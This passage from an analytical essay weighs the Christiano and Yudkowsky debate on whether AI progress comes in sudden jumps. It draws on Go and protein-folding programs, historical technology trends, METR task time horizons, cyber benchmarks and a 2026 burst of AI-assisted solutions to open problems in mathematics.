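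The big drug companies, which had the most to gain, had also stayed away. AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that they had let an outsider with almost no experience in molecular science beat them on a problem that mattered more to them than to Google. So the field had many competing groups but few engineers and little commercial investment.

Christiano's own standard is the value of research relative to its cost. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case selected because it worked. In 2021 he didn't know how useful AlphaFold 2 was and guessed that its value was fairly small.

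That guess now looks too low. Suppose 30 people worked on AlphaFold 2 for three years at $500,000 each per year, including computers. The project then cost $45 million, and a tenfold return would be $450 million. When the Nobel committee awarded part of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold 2, it said that more than two million people had used the system. The return passes tenfold if the average user gained $225 from it. Many must have gained much more, since finding one structure by experiment can take months. On this standard, AlphaFold 2 should have surprised Christiano at least somewhat, because a valuable problem had gone without a serious engineering effort for years. Some problem on the way to general AI could be neglected in the same way, although companies now look for such opportunities much harder than drug companies looked at protein structure in 2018.

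### How long the leads lasted

Other groups soon built programs like AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that began within weeks of DeepMind's paper, used the published method. Its founder, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he divided the work among volunteers' computers. Facebook trained its own program, ELF OpenGo, on about 2,000 graphics chips for roughly two weeks. In May 2018 Facebook announced that ELF OpenGo had won all 14 games against four leading Korean professionals, and 198 of 200 against a recent version of Leela Zero.

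KataGo, which David Wu described in February 2019, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, with about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo had used. Wu achieved this through many improvements to the training method, some specific to Go and others general. Sixteen months after AlphaGo Zero, a small team could therefore once again build a superhuman Go program.

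The first serious response to AlphaFold 2 came from David Baker's group, the runner-up at CASP14. The group built RoseTTAFold after seeing DeepMind outline its method but before DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold was clearly better than the older methods but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. OpenFold, which academics and companies built from DeepMind's published description and code, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy about a year after publication.

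| DeepMind's result | Follower | Delay | What the follower achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 7 months | Clearly superhuman play |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | KataGo, February 2019 | 16 months | Stronger than ELF OpenGo with about 2% of the computing |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, mid-2021 | About 7 months | Much of the gain in accuracy |
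| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months | About equal accuracy |

The Go delays don't show exactly when anyone matched AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind never released the program for others to play against. They also leave out the time DeepMind was ahead before it published its results. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper in April 2017, so it had the program at least 13 months before Facebook announced ELF OpenGo.

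Most of these followers had DeepMind's method, and all of them knew that the approach worked. The delays therefore measure how hard the systems were to copy, not how long the field would have taken to invent them, which might have been several more years on the old trends. RoseTTAFold is the most informative case for a world in which companies keep their methods secret, because Baker's group had only an outline and recovered much of the gain in about seven months.

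Competitors have sometimes caught up faster in language models, where far more groups compete. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining in detail how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores on many tests.

A seven-month lead mattered little in Go but could matter a great deal during takeoff. In Christiano's example, AI's output doubles in six months once AI takes over the research, and then in three. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, the leader completes four doublings in 11¼ months and has 16 times its original output. A rival seven months behind hasn't yet finished its first doubling and has about 1.6 times the original output. So even if competition keeps progress gradual, a constant seven-month lead can produce a roughly tenfold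 difference in output.

### Drawing the boundary of a field

A critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that its predictions depend on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but many had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly around whatever succeeded and call it uncrowded. If a small team builds general AI with an unfamiliar technique, a defender of Christiano could say that the technique had been neglected and keep the argument, even though such a result should be unlikely if the argument is right.

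Yudkowsky had made a similar point about AlphaGo. He said companies were already investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to Google's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expects important advances to come from areas with too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing, even if total spending on AI is enormous.

Christiano replied that his claim was about goals, whatever technique people use to reach them. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will pursue it in many ways, including unfamiliar ones. A new technique usually starts worse than the existing one, and in an important field it attracts heavy investment before it surpasses the existing one. He gave solar power, digital computers and self-driving cars as examples. An observer can therefore track the fairly smooth progress of both techniques and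 estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He allowed for exceptions and put the probability of the more extreme scenarios that Yudkowsky describes at 10% to 20%.

This makes the argument easier to test, but it also makes AlphaFold 2 look like stronger evidence against Christiano's view. If the goal is to find the shapes of proteins by any means, the field includes experimental laboratories, which were well funded. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2015, alone spent well over half a billion dollars, much of it on making experiments faster. A small team working on computer prediction then leapt ahead of this much larger effort, at least for ordinary single proteins.

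In Christiano's favour, the two curves were visible beforehand. Predictions had improved sharply at CASP12 and again at CASP13, so anyone following the assessments had two to four years' notice that prediction might become a serious alternative to experiment. But the heavy investment he expects before the curves cross came almost entirely from one company, and the rest of the field did not respond in time.

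A fairer use of his argument would fix the boundary in advance. One could choose a measure that people care about, add up what everyone spends on improving it, and compare that total with what a newcomer could spend. Go before AlphaGo would count as nearly empty and computer chips as very crowded. Protein structure would fall somewhere in between, depending on whether one included the experiments.

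### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky offered a result that he thought directly contradicted Christiano's view. EfficientZero, from a group of academics, learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of experience per game. On a standard set of 26 games, its average score relative to human players was 2.7 times the previous best. It built on MuZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaZero that learned the rules of its environment for itself. Games and learning by trial and error were central to DeepMind's research, so the area didn't look neglected.

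Yudkowsky argued that a ratio of scores is a poor measure of an advance's size, and asked how much more experience the older method would have needed to play as well. One outside estimate was about four times as much. Christiano thought the true figure might be higher, but said even a fourfold gain in a year wouldn't be remarkable here. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method of the year before, which had been about four times as efficient as its predecessor.

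On those guesses, efficiency had grown eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. The number of years of progress in a fourfold gain is then

ln 4 / ln 2.8 ≈ 1.3,

so EfficientZero was about four months ahead of trend. If the gain was really tenfold, it was worth 2.2 years and came a little over a year early. Both figures rest on a very short history, but neither suggests a jump on the scale of AlphaGo Zero.

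Christiano also disputed that DeepMind had invested much in this problem. Even when MuZero appeared, it didn't hold the record for learning from so little play, and in late 2020 a small academic group held it with a method that predicted the game's future states in more detail. EfficientZero in effect combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's tree search. He thought specialists would have expected the combination to work well, and that academics hadn't tried it because MuZero was hard to reimplement. He said he would be more surprised if he learned that DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress.

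Richard Ngo, another participant in the discussion, suggested that accepting this reply meant conceding that a company can neglect work it believes is on the path to its main goal. DeepMind considered both Atari games and learning from limited experience important for general AI, yet on this account it had left such an obvious improvement to outsiders. Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours was an artificial problem with almost no economic value, and that DeepMind may have cared little about it. Yudkowsky said that, on his view, the decisive step towards general AI could be just as neglected as this one.

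Christiano agreed that his view depended on this assumption. He expects whatever leads to transformative AI to receive more work beforehand than language models did in 2021, and he considered the Atari problem at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI. He said that a major application of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded area would count against his view. He would have been truly surprised, for example, if EfficientZero had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. That hasn't happened so far, and the robot systems that have attracted the most investment since then learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations. Many of them build on large models trained on text and images.

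## How often similar jumps occur elsewhere

People remember AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 because the results were striking, so the two cases can't show how common such jumps are. Suppose researchers track 200 measures of AI performance, and each has a 1% chance per decade of a jump big enough to become famous. About two famous jumps would then occur every decade, although any particular measure would almost certainly have none. Estimating the chance of a jump in general AI requires a sample that also includes trends without sudden jumps.

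### Jumps in 38 technological trends

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts compiled a collection of this kind. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. This gave them about 90 candidates, many of which they dropped because they couldn't find data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, ranging from the spans of bridges to deaths from syphilis. The table gives the results AI Impacts reported. A robust jump is one that clearly broke from the earlier trend.

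| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Total number of jumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years or more | 20 of 38 (53%) | 88 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 16 of 38 (42%) | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 15 of 38 (39%) | 39 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 12 of 38 (32%) | 14 |

Only ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can affect several trends. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a new type of superconductor.

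Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, but these jumps made up 14% of all progress.

### How selection affects the rate

The 32% in the last row is probably much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends with jumps. Suppose only 5% of all technological trends contain a large, robust jump, but these trends are nine times as likely as others to get into the study. Of every 1,000 trends, 50 have a jump and 950 don't, so the share with a jump in the study is

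(50 × 9) / (50 × 9 + 950) = 450 / 1,400 ≈ 32%.

A true rate of 5% could therefore produce the published figure. AI Impacts call their rate a loose upper bound, but the true rate could be higher because they examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps.

Nuño Sempere, who had also studied some of AI Impacts' cases independently, listed 50 technologies for *A prior for technological discontinuities* and judged that 12 of them had involved a big jump. He guessed that a proper investigation would find about a third of those jumps to be large and robust, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%. A commenter on his post suggested that even this may be too high, because AI Impacts' cases had passed several rounds of selection before anyone measured them, and jumps from a less selective list are less likely to prove large and robust.

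The rate also depends heavily on the kind of measure. In the AI Impacts data, 73 of the 88 jumps were in 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships. Six other measures were closer to the purpose of a product, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day. They contained two jumps, neither as large as 100 years.

One likely reason is that an engineer can improve a single feature enormously by sacrificing everything else. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells carried little explosive and could hit only targets the size of a city. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. Large jumps are harder to make in a feature that everyone in a field is trying to improve. Playing strength is the main purpose of a Go program,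 and accuracy is the main purpose of a structure predictor. The six measures of performance are therefore the better comparison for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2, although six is a very small sample.

### Chess and image recognition

Two of AI Impacts' 21 areas were in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The rating of the best program rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with one noticeable exception, a jump of four years in 2008.

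Even that jump came partly from better hardware. When a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, the association also moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times as much memory. The average program gained about 120 points during the change. Two other rating lists that kept their hardware also recorded a big jump, but it was roughly 120 points smaller. The new program was therefore a real advance, though a smaller one than the Swedish ratings imply.

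The list covers only programs that the association could run on its own computers, so it omits Deep Blue, the special-purpose machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. Still, 34 years without a ten-year jump is good evidence that AI can become far better than people at a difficult task without such a jump. It also fits Christiano's prediction about crowded fields.

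The other AI case was AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind the deep learning boom. Grace puts it only a few years ahead of the trend, though this estimate is weak because the trend was based on just two years of data. Still, the example shows that a system can change the direction of a field without being far ahead on the measure that made it famous.

### Jumps that begin a faster trend

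Sharp changes in the rate of progress occurred in 15 of the study's 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it is correct, a jump is a warning that further fast progress may follow.

One such jump occurred in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists discovered an unexpected family of superconductors in 1986, and one found the following year was 140 years ahead of the old trend. After that, the record rose by nearly 6 kelvin a year. But jumps don't always lead to faster progress. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser to the tallest pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000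 years.

Language models seem to have followed the first pattern in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

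Several smooth curves fitted nearly as well, so it's unclear whether there was a true break or a quick bend. All three measures also draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't accelerate.

### Time horizons

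One of the three measures comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and that the AI is usually several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

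In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days in the long run, every 185 days in 2024, and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They didn't, and he concluded that progress had become somewhat faster without any very large jumps.

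Time horizons are now growing even faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year, and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

Individual models have sometimes come early. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The number of doublings between them is

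log₂(12 / 5) ≈ 1.26.

At the long-run rate of one doubling every 7 months, this was about 9 months of progress, so Opus 4.6 was a little over 6 months early. At a more recent rate of one doubling every 4 months, it was about two and a half months early. The post's author had just forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and now thought this was too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which suggests the original forecast was quite good, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

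The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples also don't always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the recent speed of growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

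A more serious limitation is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's.

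### A steep trend and a break

Horizons grew from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months. At the old rate of one doubling every 7 months, this would have taken 33 months. A forecast from the old trend would have been off by more than a year, even though no single model was more than several months ahead of the trend set by its predecessors. AI Impacts' method would record no discontinuity here, because each new model is only slightly early and after a few of them the faster rate becomes the trend.

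The difference matters because it affects how much warning people get. Suppose an ability has to grow 16-fold before it transforms some industry. If it doubles every 4 months, this takes 16 months, and after 8 months anyone can see that it has quadrupled. If it instead barely grows for 16 months and then jumps to the same level, nobody has any warning. A government that needs 6 months to respond would have enough time only in the first case.

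A trend can be too steep to offer this advantage. With a doubling time of one month, the same 16-fold growth takes only 4 months, and the slow government misses it entirely. So it matters whether the trend is still getting steeper, and whether AI is the reason.

METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. It had no decisive evidence for this (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most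 informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

This is a weak form of the feedback Yudkowsky described in 2008. So far it has made a trend steeper over about a year, which is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden foom.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about 3 months.

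These tests mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million worth of free use, so more searching could explain much of the rise. When the developers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had probably already found most of curl's flaws.

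Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it would amount to nearly two doublings if hacking ability grew as fast as METR's time horizons. The lead is still modest, and part of it may have come from greater resources. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos is on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, though he counts the renewed ability to build larger models as a separate break.

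He also thinks Mythos crossed a threshold at which AI's hacking skills became frightening, and *5 Takes on Mythos* makes the same point. A model that is 7 months early on a smooth index can still be the first that reliably turns a known flaw into a working attack, and defenders then have to repair flaws much faster. A version of Mythos from partway through its development was about level with GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's staff could watch it improve in stages, as DeepMind's could with AlphaGo.

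### How steady improvement can look sudden

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is more obvious but harder to measure in years. In this test, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70% on that version, and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models.

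This jump can't be converted into years of progress because there was no earlier trend. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points, and more scores near zero would not help much, because a model that is close to succeeding and one that is far from it can both score 0%.

A rise like this doesn't require a sudden change in ability. Epoch AI's researchers, like many who design tests, use a formula in which a model's chance of success on a task depends on the gap between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b. In its simplest form, this is

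chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a month, from 5 to 13. One test has only tasks of difficulty 10. A second test has equal numbers of tasks of difficulty 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20.

| Month | Ability | Score when all tasks are equally hard | Score when difficulty varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 7 | 5% | 39% |
| 4 | 9 | 27% | 45% |
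| 6 | 11 | 73% | 55% |
| 8 | 13 | 95% | 61% |

On the first test, the model goes from almost complete failure to almost complete success in eight months, with nearly half of the gain between months 4 and 6. On the second test, the same model improves by only a few points a month. ARC-AGI-3 may have behaved like the first test, but its scores can't confirm this, because a real leap in ability would have produced a similar rise.

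In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) thinks this problem affects every measure of AI. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale with equal units, like degrees of temperature, and AI ability has no such scale. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. He also points out that even occasional success at some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, would be transformative. If he is right, all the estimates in years, including those for Go and proteins, depend on the choice of scale. They are still useful for comparing a result with what people could have predicted from the same scale.

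### Famous problems in mathematics

The most dramatic recent example is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, most of them during a wave of AI results. That exceeds the total for 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models.

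If there were at most 31 solutions in the 34 years to 2025, the old rate was no more than 0.91 a year, and the recent burst amounts to

32 / 0.91 ≈ 35 years of progress

in half a year. A different baseline makes it larger. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 117 years, meaning that half of them remained unsolved after that time. At that rate, reducing 100 open problems to 68 would take 117 × log₂(100/68), or about 65 years.

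On either figure, this would be a moderate discontinuity, far larger than the one in Go. But this result depends on plotting the record every six months. If the 32 solutions came at an even pace, each month had about five, which would have taken less than six years at the old rate. In a monthly plot, no jump would then pass the ten-year threshold, and after three months AI Impacts would accept the faster rate as a new, steep trend.

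Publication dates make the progress look more abrupt than it was. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day in October, after giving its model about 4,000 to try. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. When attempts are this cheap, a company can try thousands of problems as soon as its model is good enough to solve some of them, and years' worth of solutions can arrive together.

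Counts of solved problems also depend on how hard people look for existing solutions. Thomas Bloom's website lists the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had updated the list. This matters much less for djbinder's top 100, because mathematicians would notice a solution to a famous problem.

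Mathematics may therefore resemble the first test in the table, with many famous problems just beyond what AI could do in 2025. In July of that year, AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This was some warning, but few people would have inferred from it that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved 16 months later. djbinder thinks the closest parallel to mathematicians' shock is what Go players went through after AlphaGo.

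### What this means for the two sides

Christiano and Hanson can point out that large breaks are rare in measures of what people are trying to improve. Chess had none in 34 years, and the clearest measured jump by a recent general-purpose model put it about seven months ahead of the trend. One company also didn't get far ahead of the others. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend in hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic both solved famous mathematical problems in the same autumn. This is roughly what Christiano expected from a field with so many well-funded competitors.

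Yudkowsky can reply that these comparisons would not have helped anyone prepare. Within 20 months, the old trend in time horizons was off by more than a year, and within six months, the old rate in mathematics was off by decades. Mathematics is also better evidence for him than Go or protein structure in one respect, because the systems responsible were general models that could also write software and answer legal questions.

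But his argument for a fast takeoff needs the thresholds for many different abilities to lie close together. They apparently did within mathematics, though they seem to be much further apart across different kinds of work, since METR's staff could find no use for any of the evaluations AI had designed in the same month that it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.
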